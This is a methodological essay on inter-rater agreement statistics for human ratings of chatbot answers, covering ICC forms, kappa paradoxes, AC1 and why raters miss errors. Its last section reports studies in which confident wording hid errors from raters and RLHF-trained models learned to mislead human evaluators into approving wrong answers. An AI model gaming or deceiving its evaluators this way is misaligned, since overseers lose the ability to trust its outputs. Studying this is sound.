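The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. The raters never disagree by more than one point on the seven best answers (1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10). Yet the single-rater ICC for those seven alone is 0.44, lower than the 0.57 for the full table, which includes the large disagreement about Answer 9. Because the seven answers are so similar in quality, one-point differences between raters make up more of the variance. A study of several good chatbots can therefore easily get a low ICC even if its raters are careful. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, warn that a low ICC can reflect a lack of variety among the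 items, and they advise using at least 30 varied items and three raters where possible.

### One rater or the average of three

A MOS for an answer is an average, and averages vary less than single ratings. If one rater is a little generous about an answer and another a little harsh, their errors partly cancel out. The formula for the average of k raters therefore divides the variance from raters and the residual by k:

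$$\text{ICC}_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+(\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}})/k}$$

For the ten answers, the intraclass correlation for the average of three raters is 0.719/(0.719 + 0.533/3) = 0.80. This is higher than the single-rater figure of 0.57 because averaging reduces the error, not because the raters agree more. The 0.80 estimates how closely these three raters' averages would correlate with those of another three similar raters.

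The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result directly from the single-rater ICC, here written ρ:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{average}} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The average of ten raters would have a reliability of 0.93. With a large enough panel, the average can be highly reliable even if the members barely agree. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated how warm 15 people seemed. The study reported only the reliability of the average of all 30 ratings, which was 0.90, but drew conclusions about individual observers, whose reliability was below 0.30.

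The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the reliability of a single rater. The dental study's ICCs of 0.486 for accuracy and 0.349 for quality were for the average of three dentists, so the ICCs for one dentist would be about 0.24 and 0.15. These lower figures would apply if a patient asked one of those dentists whether a chatbot's reply was any good.

Ten Hove and colleagues say that the choice between the single-rater ICC and the average ICC depends on how people will use the scores, not on how many raters took part in the reliability study. If three people rate every answer and the researchers analyze the averages, the average ICC is the right one. If three people rate a trial sample and then divide up the remaining answers, with one rater per answer, only the single-rater ICC applies.

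Researchers can also use a trial to decide how many raters they need. For the ten answers, the estimate of 0.57 suggests that three raters are enough for an average ICC of 0.80. Shrout and Fleiss advise planning from the lower end of the confidence interval instead, which is 0.18 here and raises the required number to 19. Rating more answers in the trial would narrow the interval and probably cost far less than hiring 16 more people.

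### Strict raters and the six forms of the ICC

Shrout and Fleiss distinguish six forms of the ICC. A one-way model is for studies in which each item has its own set of raters, so differences in strictness cannot be separated from other disagreement. Two-way models are for studies in which the same people rate every item. The agreement version counts differences in strictness as error, and the consistency version ignores them. Each of these three models has a single-rater form and an average form. The table shows all six forms for Shrout and Fleiss's example, in which four people rated six items, and for the ten answers.

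| Form of ICC | Usual label | Shrout and Fleiss's example | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, single rater | ICC(1,1) | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Two-way agreement, single rater | ICC(2,1) | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Two-way consistency, single rater | ICC(3,1) | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| One-way, average | ICC(1,k) | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Two-way agreement, average | ICC(2,k) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Two-way consistency, average | ICC(3,k) | 0.91 | 0.79 |

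In Shrout and Fleiss's example, differences in rater strictness account for about twice as much variance as differences between items, which makes the agreement and consistency figures far apart. Raters A, B and C are about equally strict, so for the ten answers only the choice between single-rater and average-rater figures matters.

If B were stricter and gave every answer one point less, the single-rater agreement ICC would fall from 0.57 to 0.46, but the consistency ICC would stay at 0.55. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three single-rater forms because a consistency figure above the agreement figure is a sign of systematic bias between raters.

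Statisticians have disagreed about whether the consistency version of the intraclass correlation measures reliability. Bartko argued in the 1970s that it is never appropriate for raters. Shrout and Fleiss called this restriction unwarranted. If one fixed group rates everything and the researchers only want to correlate the scores with something else, a strict rater shifts all the scores equally, which doesn't change the correlation.

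Ten Hove and colleagues resolve most of this by asking whether the scores will be used in absolute or relative terms. Publishing an MOS of 4.1 is an absolute use, as is requiring an answer to average at least 4 before a clinic shows it to patients. A stricter panel would change the result in either case, so the agreement ICC is the right one. Comparing chatbots that the same people rated is a relative use, so the consistency ICC is enough. They also argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat their raters as the only ones of interest, because the raters in a study nearly always represent a larger group who could have done the job.

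The distinction becomes less clear when raters overlap only partly. One answer may happen to get strict raters and another lenient ones, so strictness affects even a relative comparison. For this case, ten Hove and colleagues add part of the rater variance back into the error of the consistency ICC:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = q\,\sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{\hat{k}}$$

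Here k̂ is the harmonic mean of the number of raters per answer. If half the answers have two raters and half have three, k̂ is 2.4. The factor q measures how little the raters overlap. It is 0 when every rater rates every answer and rises to 1/k̂ when no two answers share a rater, in which case the agreement and consistency versions of the ICC are the same. An ICC can therefore handle missing ratings too, though it requires more elaborate software than the textbook analysis of variance.

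### Two coefficients for the same student chatbot

*Unjamming Deferrals*, the student chatbot study with three raters and a scale from 0 to 2, reports several coefficients for the same ratings. The Cohen's kappa in the table is linear-weighted and averaged over the three pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Replies | Fleiss' kappa | Weighted Cohen's kappa | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 39 | 0.848 | 0.87 | 0.894 |
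| Correctness | 43 | 0.519 | 0.60 | 0.687 |

For groundedness, the coefficients barely differ because there was little disagreement. For correctness, the raters were unanimous on only 56% of the replies, and alpha is 0.17 higher than Fleiss' kappa. The paper attributes the gap to the frequent splits between a 1 and a 2, which Fleiss' kappa counts as complete disagreements. It therefore prefers ordinal alpha but reports both coefficients, and the gap between them shows that the disagreements were mostly small.

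A small disagreement may still matter on a three-point scale. If 2 means a reply is correct and 1 means it is only partly correct, a student deciding whether to miss an exam needs to know which score is right. Fleiss' kappa is the more relevant figure for someone who will act only on replies with full marks, but it would be better to recode the scores as "fully correct" or "not fully correct" and calculate agreement on those.

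The raters also scored replies from a higher-precision version of the same model. On the replies that the study used to compare human raters with automated ones, alpha was 0.661 for groundedness and 0.643 for correctness, so the wide gap between the two criteria almost disappeared. The paper's finding that its raters agree strongly on groundedness but less on correctness may therefore depend on which replies they scored.

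### Choosing a coefficient

The table below collects the results for the ten answers, with and without the one that contains a technical error.

| Coefficient | Ten answers | Without Answer 9 | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.15 | 0.18 | Unordered categories, same number of ratings per answer |
| Alpha, nominal | 0.18 | 0.21 | Unordered categories, with or without gaps |
| Alpha, ordinal | 0.61 | 0.64 | Ordered grades whose steps may be unequal |
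| Alpha, interval | 0.56 | 0.64 | Grades with equal steps, with or without gaps |
| ICC, agreement, one rater | 0.57 | 0.65 | Numerical scores that people will use one at a time |
| ICC, agreement, average of three | 0.80 | 0.85 | Numerical scores that people will use as averages |

The same thirty ratings can thus produce a coefficient as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.80. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers can use this freedom to search for the coefficient that makes their ratings look most reliable. The best protection is to choose one before collecting data, and the type of data usually determines which one to use.

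Fleiss' kappa suits judgments whose categories have no order, such as the reason an answer failed. For ordered ratings, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends weighted kappa or a weighted alpha, and for continuous scores it suggests combining the ICC with an error measure such as the average size of the differences. Artstein and Poesio think weighted coefficients like alpha suit many language tasks better than kappa, but caution that their values are harder to interpret because they depend on the distances chosen between categories.

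An absolute-agreement ICC or Krippendorff's alpha with interval distances suits ratings that go into a MOS, because both treat the steps of the scale as equal, as the MOS does. The ICC can describe the reliability of the averages, and alpha is simpler to use when ratings are missing. A study that reports the ICC for averages should also report the single-rater ICC, because readers who see only 0.80 may think that any one of the raters would have been nearly as reliable.

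Papers also need to name the coefficient in full. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure in psychology, is a different statistic from Krippendorff's. Shrout and Fleiss note that Cronbach's alpha equals the consistency ICC for the average of all raters, which is 0.79 for the ten answers. A paper could therefore correctly report either "α = 0.79" (Cronbach's) or "α = 0.56" (Krippendorff's) for these ratings. For an ICC, Koo and Li ask authors to report the software, the model, whether the figure is for one rater or an average, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and the confidence interval.

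## How to read an agreement figure

Papers often describe an agreement coefficient with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". Most of these words come from a 1977 paper by the biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who named six ranges of kappa.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
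| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Landis and Koch had no evidence that agreement changes in kind at 0.41 or 0.61. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, a statistics paper, notes that they admitted the boundaries were arbitrary but still recommended the scale as a guideline.

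### Other cut-offs

In a 1981 textbook, Joseph Fleiss called a kappa above 0.75 excellent, one from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good, and anything lower poor. Krippendorff was stricter about his alpha. He advised researchers to rely on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a similar scale, on which an alpha below 0.67 is poor and one from 0.67 to 0.79 is moderate. Koo and Li's scale for the ICC starts "moderate" at 0.5, "good" at 0.75 and "excellent" at 0.9.

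A coefficient of 0.65 could therefore be called substantial, fair to good, moderate or poor, depending on the scale. The dentists' ICC of 0.486 for clinical accuracy, which Ispir and colleagues called "poor", would be "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

The choice of coefficient matters at least as much as the choice of scale. The table below applies Landis and Koch's labels to the ten answers, as many papers would, even though Landis and Koch meant them for kappa.

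| Coefficient | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.15 | Slight |
| Cohen's kappa, A and B | 0.30 | Fair |
| Alpha, interval | 0.56 | Moderate |
| ICC, agreement, one rater | 0.57 | Moderate |
| Alpha, ordinal | 0.61 | Substantial |
| Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights, A and B | 0.79 | Substantial |
| ICC, agreement, average of three | 0.80 | Substantial |

A researcher could describe the agreement on these ten answers as anything from slight to substantial without miscalculating. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, both alphas are too low for even a tentative conclusion.

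Even for a single coefficient, one set of cut-offs can't suit every study. Roger Bakeman and colleagues showed in 1997 that kappa depends on the number of categories. Suppose two raters each choose the right category 85% of the time and the categories are equally common. Their kappa will be 0.49 with two categories and 0.66 with five, so equally accurate raters would have "moderate" agreement in one study and "substantial" agreement in another. The consequences of error also differ. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* (2025), a study of growth lines in baby teeth, notes that agreement considered good in psychology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work.

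Labels also hide uncertainty. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* uses a method from the statistician Kilem Gwet that accounts for the margin of error by choosing the highest label that the true agreement reaches with 95% confidence. Cohen's kappa for A and B is 0.30, or "fair", but its standard error is 0.18. We can be just under 95% confident that the true value is above zero, so their agreement is "poor" under Gwet's method. That label is harsh for two people who never differed by more than a point, but ten answers are too few to support a better one.

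### High agreement with a low kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti's 1990 paper *High agreement but low kappa* describes a more serious difficulty. Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, which is how common each category is among the items. Suppose two raters judge 100 chatbot answers as correct or incorrect. The table shows two possible results, each with 90% agreement.

| Set of answers | Both say correct | Both say incorrect | Only first says correct | Only second says correct | Kappa |
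|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.05 |

In the balanced set, each rater calls half the answers correct, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each rater calls 95% of the answers correct. Two people doing so at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers, slightly more than the 90% these raters agreed on, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095 = −0.05. The label falls from "substantial" to "poor" although the raters agree on the same number of answers in both sets.

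Researchers call this the prevalence paradox or the kappa paradox. It looks less paradoxical when we compare the answers each rater rejected. In the balanced set, when one rater called an answer incorrect, the other did too in 45 cases out of 50. In the lopsided set, each rater rejected five answers and they had none in common, which is the lowest agreement possible with five rejections each.

Kappa for the lopsided set is also very sensitive to a single answer. If both raters had rejected one of the 90 answers they both accepted, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.11. The usual confidence interval, calculated with the formula from Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, runs from −0.09 to −0.02, which is far too narrow. The bootstrap fails as well, because it can only redraw answers from the study, and the study has no answer that both raters rejected.

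### AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa

Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 in the early 2000s to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but uses a different estimate of chance agreement. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain where that figure comes from. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and flip a coin for others. Only the items with a coin flip can produce chance agreement, and the raters will agree on half of those. Nobody can see which items these are, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the ratings split between the two categories. If π is the average share of answers that the raters call correct, the estimate is 4π(1 − π). Half of this is the chance agreement:

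$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

In the lopsided set π is 0.95, so the estimated share of coin flips is 0.19 and chance agreement is 0.095. AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.89. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) explains that Gwet blamed the paradox on how kappa calculates chance agreement. Chance agreement can never exceed 0.5 in AC1, but it reached 0.905 in kappa for these answers.

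The estimate of how often raters flip coins is crude. For the balanced set it is 100%, which would mean that at least one rater flipped a coin for every answer. The two raters would then have agreed about half the time, but they agreed 90% of the time.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa, which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, is simpler. It sets chance agreement at 0.5 for any judgment with two categories, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus one. It is 0.80 for both the balanced and the lopsided set. Its weakness is that it only rescales the percentage agreement, so it adds no information.

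### The dispute over AC1

Defenders of AC1 argue that kappa can be low for reasons raters do not control. If a chatbot gets 95% of its answers right, two careful raters will both call nearly all of them correct, but most of that agreement is attributed to chance when kappa is calculated. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, tested both coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*. Nine raters interviewed 67 patients, and the team found AC1 more stable than kappa. A later simulation study by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao also found that AC1 often varied less from sample to sample.

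Vach and Gerke reply that 2π(1 − π) is how often two raters would disagree if they rated independently and both used a given category at the same rate, π. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. As one category becomes more common, raters agree by chance more often, yet AC1 rises for the same percentage agreement.

They give an example in which two raters each call 90% of items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those shares. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Similarly, if raters had ignored the answers in the lopsided set and called 95% of them correct at random, AC1 would have averaged about 0.895, slightly above the 0.89 the actual raters achieved.

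*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) reports simulations that support part of each side's case. Some simulated raters saw the true label but got it wrong 10% of the time. Others ignored the items and assigned labels at random. The kappa in the table is a version of Fleiss' kappa for items that can have several labels.

| Simulated raters | Prevalence of each label | Kappa | AC1 | Prevalence-adjusted |
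|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 50% | 0.634 | 0.647 | 0.641 |
| Right 90% of the time | 80% | 0.524 | 0.711 | 0.641 |
| Ignoring the items | 50% | −0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Ignoring the items | 80% | −0.004 | 0.532 | 0.362 |

As AC1's defenders say, kappa is lower for equally accurate raters when a label is common. But AC1 is higher for them, so it isn't a stable measure of their accuracy either. More worryingly, AC1 is above 0.5 for raters who never looked at the items, while kappa is close to zero for them whatever the prevalence.

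Menzner and Leidner also show how unused categories can inflate AC1. Three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four sentences from news articles and used only 11 of the types. AC1 was 0.903 with all 31 types but 0.646 with only those 11, while Menzner and Leidner's version of kappa was 0.232 both times. A team that asks raters to check chatbot answers against a long list of possible errors could raise AC1 by padding the list with errors that no chatbot makes.

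Whether agreement that something is absent should count depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers inspecting an aircraft, who should leave most boxes on a list of defects unticked and whose agreement that a defect is absent may be valuable. They advise choosing a main coefficient in advance and reporting another beside it, but do not recommend the same one for every study.

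For judgments of correctness, the critics seem to have the better argument. People read these agreement figures mainly to find out whether raters can spot a wrong answer, and the raters of the lopsided set never showed that they could. But their kappa of −0.05 doesn't show that they can't, because a study with so few rejected answers could hardly settle the question. The best remedy is to include more answers that are likely to be wrong, since a different formula can't make up for having too few of them.

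Landis and Koch's labels make the dispute harder to follow, because many papers apply them to AC1 as well as kappa. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026) reports both coefficients for 1,170 decisions about whether patients had a valid reason for a catheter. One rater agreed with a senior colleague on 91.2% of them. Kappa was 0.630 (95% interval 0.561 to 0.697) and AC1 was 0.885 (0.859 to 0.910). Agreement on the same decisions was "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

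Vach and Gerke say researchers should not use these labels for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) gives the same advice. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a role of its own, with its own labels. But they object to criticizing researchers for using kappa and urging them to switch to AC1 with the old labels, as a letter to a medical journal did. They call this "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

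### Rare behaviors in chatbot messages

Ibrahim and colleagues give a real example of very high agreement with a very low coefficient. They studied how often chatbots behave as if they were human, for example by claiming a childhood or expressing empathy. Thirty-seven professional raters marked each of 13 behaviors as present or absent in a sample of 924 exchanges, with three raters for each judgment.

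The table shows three of the behaviors. The last two columns show how often raters marked the behavior as present and, when one rater had marked it, how often a second rater did too. Both columns are estimates calculated from the published agreement and alpha.

| Behavior | Agreement | Alpha | Marked present | Confirmed by a second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87.45% | 0.616 | 21% | 70% |
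| Empathy | 55.57% | 0.111 | 50% | 56% |
| Explicit reference to a relationship with the user | 95.57% | 0.101 | 2.5% | 12% |

Alpha is almost the same for empathy and for references to a relationship, although agreement differs by 40 percentage points. Raters disagreed about empathy in nearly half of all comparisons. They almost always agreed that a message did not refer to a relationship, but when one rater thought it did, another usually disagreed.

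Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the low alphas partly to imbalance in the data, which can lower alpha even when agreement is high. But the 0.101 still matters to anyone trying to find messages that refer to a relationship, because one rater's "present" would poorly predict the next rater's answer. The paper describes its alphas as ranging from poor to moderate, but all 13 are below its own threshold of 0.67 for "moderate".

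The same thing happens when the raters are language models. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge the same chatbot replies in six languages. One model's verdicts on whether a reply to a request for advice was a refusal matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00 because there were almost no refusals. The team reports both figures because alpha can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, while the percentage can be misleadingly high.

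### Two tax lawyers and nine criteria

*From Judgments to Issues* shows the paradox on a five-point scale. For 28 legal issues, two experts with doctorates in tax law used nine criteria to rate what a language model had extracted from Italian court judgments. The paper's main coefficient is AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. It was at least 0.93 on every criterion. Weighted kappa, which the paper also reports, was much lower on most criteria and negative on one, the form of the summaries.

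For that criterion, the experts agreed exactly on the grade for 78.6% of the summaries and never differed by more than one point. AC2 was 0.98, but weighted kappa was −0.11. The paper calls this a textbook case of the kappa paradox and considers AC2 the more faithful figure, because kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the grades are the same.

Only one set of grades fits the published averages and agreement rates. Both experts gave a 5 to 22 of the summaries. One expert gave a 4 to four others, the second gave a 4 to two others, and no summary got a 4 from both. This is a smaller version of the lopsided set. AC2 reflects the experts' agreement that the summaries were very well written, but they did not agree on which ones fell short.

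The unused grades also help explain why AC2 is so high. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts as 94% agreement. If the scale had included only the two grades the experts used, the same ratings would have given a coefficient of about 0.74.

The two averages, 4.86 and 4.93, are more informative than either coefficient about whether the summaries were generally well written. Kappa is the figure to use for finding the weak summaries. The paper helpfully reports enough figures for readers to check this.

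### Discarding raters who disagree

Some researchers use agreement cut-offs to decide whose ratings to keep. An older example is *PREDICT* (Malekzadeh, Gheibi and Mohades, 2021), which describes a program that suggests Persian words to match a description. Twenty-nine experts in Persian linguistics rated how well each word fitted, from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated linear-weighted kappa for each pair of experts, then averaged each expert's results. The Mean Opinion Score excluded ratings from anyone whose average was below 0.41, the bottom of Landis and Koch's "moderate" range. On average, 27 of the 29 experts remained.

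Excluding the two experts probably made little difference to the scores. Even if they had graded a full point lower than everyone else, leaving them out would have raised the MOS by only 0.07. The rule can distort the scores much more in a small panel. Among the three raters of the ten answers, the average linear kappa is 0.51 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.25 for C. The rule would discard both B and C, leaving only A's grades in the MOS.

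The rule keeps the specialist in that case, but it could discard the specialist from a different panel. Suppose B were a second layperson who gave the same grades as C, and the test had an eleventh answer that, like Answer 9, A rated 1 and both laypeople rated 4. A's average kappa would be 0.34 and each layperson's would be 0.67, so the rule would discard A, the only rater who noticed the errors. The average for each of the two faulty answers would then rise from 3 to 4, and the remaining raters would agree perfectly.

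An agreement figure is likely to be too high if the researchers calculated it after removing the raters who lowered it. The confidence interval around the MOS may also be too narrow for the same reason.

Prevalence also affects kappa. When almost every answer is good, kappa can be low however careful the raters are. The two tax lawyers would have passed the 0.41 cut-off on only two of their nine criteria.

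Researchers need to remove raters who click at random. They can identify these raters more safely from evidence that does not depend on opinion, such as finishing faster than anyone could read the answers. If researchers exclude raters for disagreeing, they should set the rule in advance and publish the MOS with and without those raters.

### What to ask for

A reader first needs the raw agreement, which on a five-point scale means both the share of identical grades and the share within one point of each other. The reader then needs the number of grades in each category. For two raters, these counts are most useful in a table of how often each combination of grades occurred, because it shows whether both raters ever gave the same answers low grades. With more raters, a study can report how often a second rater confirmed a low grade.

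An agreement figure should be reported with the coefficient's full name, including any weights, and a confidence interval. The method used to calculate the interval is also worth checking. Gwet warns in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a variance formula in widely used software, including SPSS, is not valid for confidence intervals around Fleiss' kappa.

On the ten answers, pairs of raters gave the same grade 40% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. From lowest to highest, the five grades received 1, 4, 4, 13 and 8 ratings. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater was 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.86. The largest disagreement was between the specialist and the layperson over Answer 9.

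## Why raters miss technical errors

The specialist gave Answer 9 a 1 and the layperson gave it a 4, for an average of 2.5, halfway between "poor" and "fair". Including B's rating of 2 lowers the average to 2.33, the same as for Answer 6, and a reader couldn't tell from that score that there was a technical error.

A different panel would have produced a different result. The table below shows the effect of changing the grades for Answer 9 while keeping the other 27 ratings the same. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with interval distances.

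| Panel for Answer 9 | Grades | Average for Answer 9 | MOS for all ten answers | Alpha for all ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 3.77 | 0.56 |
| Three laypeople who miss the error | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 0.64 |
| Three specialists who see it | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 3.63 | 0.81 |

With three laypeople, the MOS rises to 3.93 and the agreement figure to 0.64. The study would look better than the original, although its raters would have missed the only serious error in the set. The specialists also agree perfectly about Answer 9. Their alpha is higher than the laypeople's only because their three 1s widen the spread of the ratings, which increases the disagreement expected by chance.

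### Checking takes longer than reading

Some raters miss an error because they don't know enough to check the claim. Others know enough, or could look it up, but don't spend the time. Both groups have to choose a grade, so they go by what they can see quickly, such as the answer's fluency, length, confident tone and layout.

Programmers can miss errors in answers about programming even when they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, a human answer and a ChatGPT answer to each of eight questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. ChatGPT got five of the eight wrong; its free version then ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The participants could search the web and test code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.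 All of them tested code from at least one answer, yet they failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time.

The participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, with two answers per question. That is roughly two minutes per answer, including the time to grade it on four criteria. The researchers spent about 216 person-hours labeling 517 ChatGPT answers, or 25 minutes per answer. They compared each sentence with the accepted human answers and with documentation, and labeled errors as well as other faults, such as wordiness. A rater with a long list of answers to grade probably works closer to the participants' speed.

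Many of the errors were also hard to spot at a glance. Only 2% of the faults in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running. Nearly half were logic errors, and code with these can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing.

When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 said that the explanations had seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six said they lacked expertise. However, the researchers found no significant link between missing an error and self-reported familiarity with the topic. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because a real link could easily go undetected among 12 people and self-reports may be inaccurate, but it does suggest that people who know a topic can still miss errors.

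The average grades were more accurate than the individual judgments. Participants gave ChatGPT's answers 3.21 out of 5 for correctness and the human answers 4.41, so they ranked the two sources correctly. Raters who miss four errors in ten can still rank two sources correctly if one makes many more errors than the other. They are less likely to do so with two current chatbots that each make only a few errors.

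Raters may not realize when they have missed an error. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how logical comments were, some of which contained fallacies. The raters found certain fallacies, such as hasty generalization, harder to detect than others. Their confidence in their ratings stayed about the same whether or not a comment contained a fallacy. Asking raters how sure they are may therefore do little to identify the errors they missed.

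### Confident wording and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much an answer's tone affects the errors people report. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to change the tone. One instruction was to be authoritative and persuasive, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked whether each reply contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

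| Tone of the replies | Factual errors, according to the crowd | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowd ranked the three groups of replies for accuracy in the reverse of the order the researchers found, rating the confident replies most accurate when they were the least. Even if every error the crowd reported was real, it found fewer than one in ten of the errors in the confident replies, compared with more than half of those in the cautious ones. The cautious replies did contain fewer errors, partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

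The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing. But that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

The crowd workers had instructions to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60 pence for checking two replies for seven kinds of error. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes' work. The researchers probably knew little more than the crowd workers about most of the products and household tasks in question, so their main advantage was likely the time they took.

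A separate group graded the overall quality of the same replies from 1 to 5. These grades correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the replies seemed. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, because better replies may also sound more assured. In an earlier experiment, they estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall grade more than any other type of error, and that factual errors had a much smaller effect. People also preferred longer replies, until the text became repetitive.

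*Style Over Substance* (2023) tested length against accuracy by including answers with deliberate factual errors and answers that were correct but short. It ranked them by Elo rating, a chess system that scores competitors by their wins and losses, starting here from 1000. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers with several minor factual errors scored 1206 and short correct ones scored 1096. With human judges, most scores stayed near 1000, so the ratings hardly separated the answers. The crowd workers did little fact-checking. The experts did more but still missed errors, and they tended to favor whichever answer came second.

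Chatbots can also learn to exploit these habits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people given three to ten minutes per item approved a model's wrong answers more often after it was trained on human preferences, even though it had not improved at the tasks.

The four experiments on tone, length, and missed errors in programming answers or after preference training all used models from 2024 or earlier. More recent work suggests that raters still have the same habits. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people grade several chatbots' answers to interdisciplinary tasks in three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with other criteria, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers because they were well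 written. The study was small and relied partly on the evaluators' own observations, so it is better evidence that the problem still occurs than of how common it is.

### Raters who know the subject

The obvious remedy is to hire raters qualified in the subject. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, did this for answers to 300 questions about climate change. Their 32 raters all had at least an undergraduate degree in a climate-related field and had passed an admission test. Three of them graded each answer on four criteria of presentation and four of substance, using a five-point scale for each.

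The raters agreed more closely about language than about facts. Across the seven models in the study, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 for whether an answer was free of grammar, spelling and punctuation mistakes, and from 0.46 to 0.62 for accuracy. Alpha was lower for accuracy than for language with every model. Tone was an exception among the presentation criteria, with alphas from 0.25 to 0.48, perhaps because a statement about climate policy can seem neutral to one rater and like propaganda to another.

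All three raters can see a spelling mistake in the text, but a rater has to compare the text with something else to find a factual error. The climate study's instructions made this harder by allowing only a quick lookup and telling raters to choose "I don't know" rather than do further research.

Raters who gave a low grade also had to select a reason from a list. When the low grade was for accuracy, they often disagreed about whether the answer was "incorrect" (alpha 0.01 to 0.45). When it was for how an answer handled uncertainty, they agreed more about whether the answer had failed to state how certain a finding was (alpha 0.55 to 0.91). Bulian and colleagues suggest that "incorrect" may have been too general a label.

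The study also tested raters directly with 30 examples, each written to contain a particular flaw. The majority of a three-person panel found 60% of the flaws, and 77% when shown GPT-4's critique of each answer. The study's list of possible problems covered both style and substance, so some of these flaws may have been stylistic, and the figures don't measure only how well people spot false statements.

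These raters gave ChatGPT the best grades of the seven models for style, clarity and correct language, but placed it between fourth and last on every criterion of substance, so they were clearly not just rewarding good prose. They might not have made this distinction unaided, since they normally had GPT-4's critiques in front of them. A wrong critique could also have led all three raters to the same mistake and raised their agreement.

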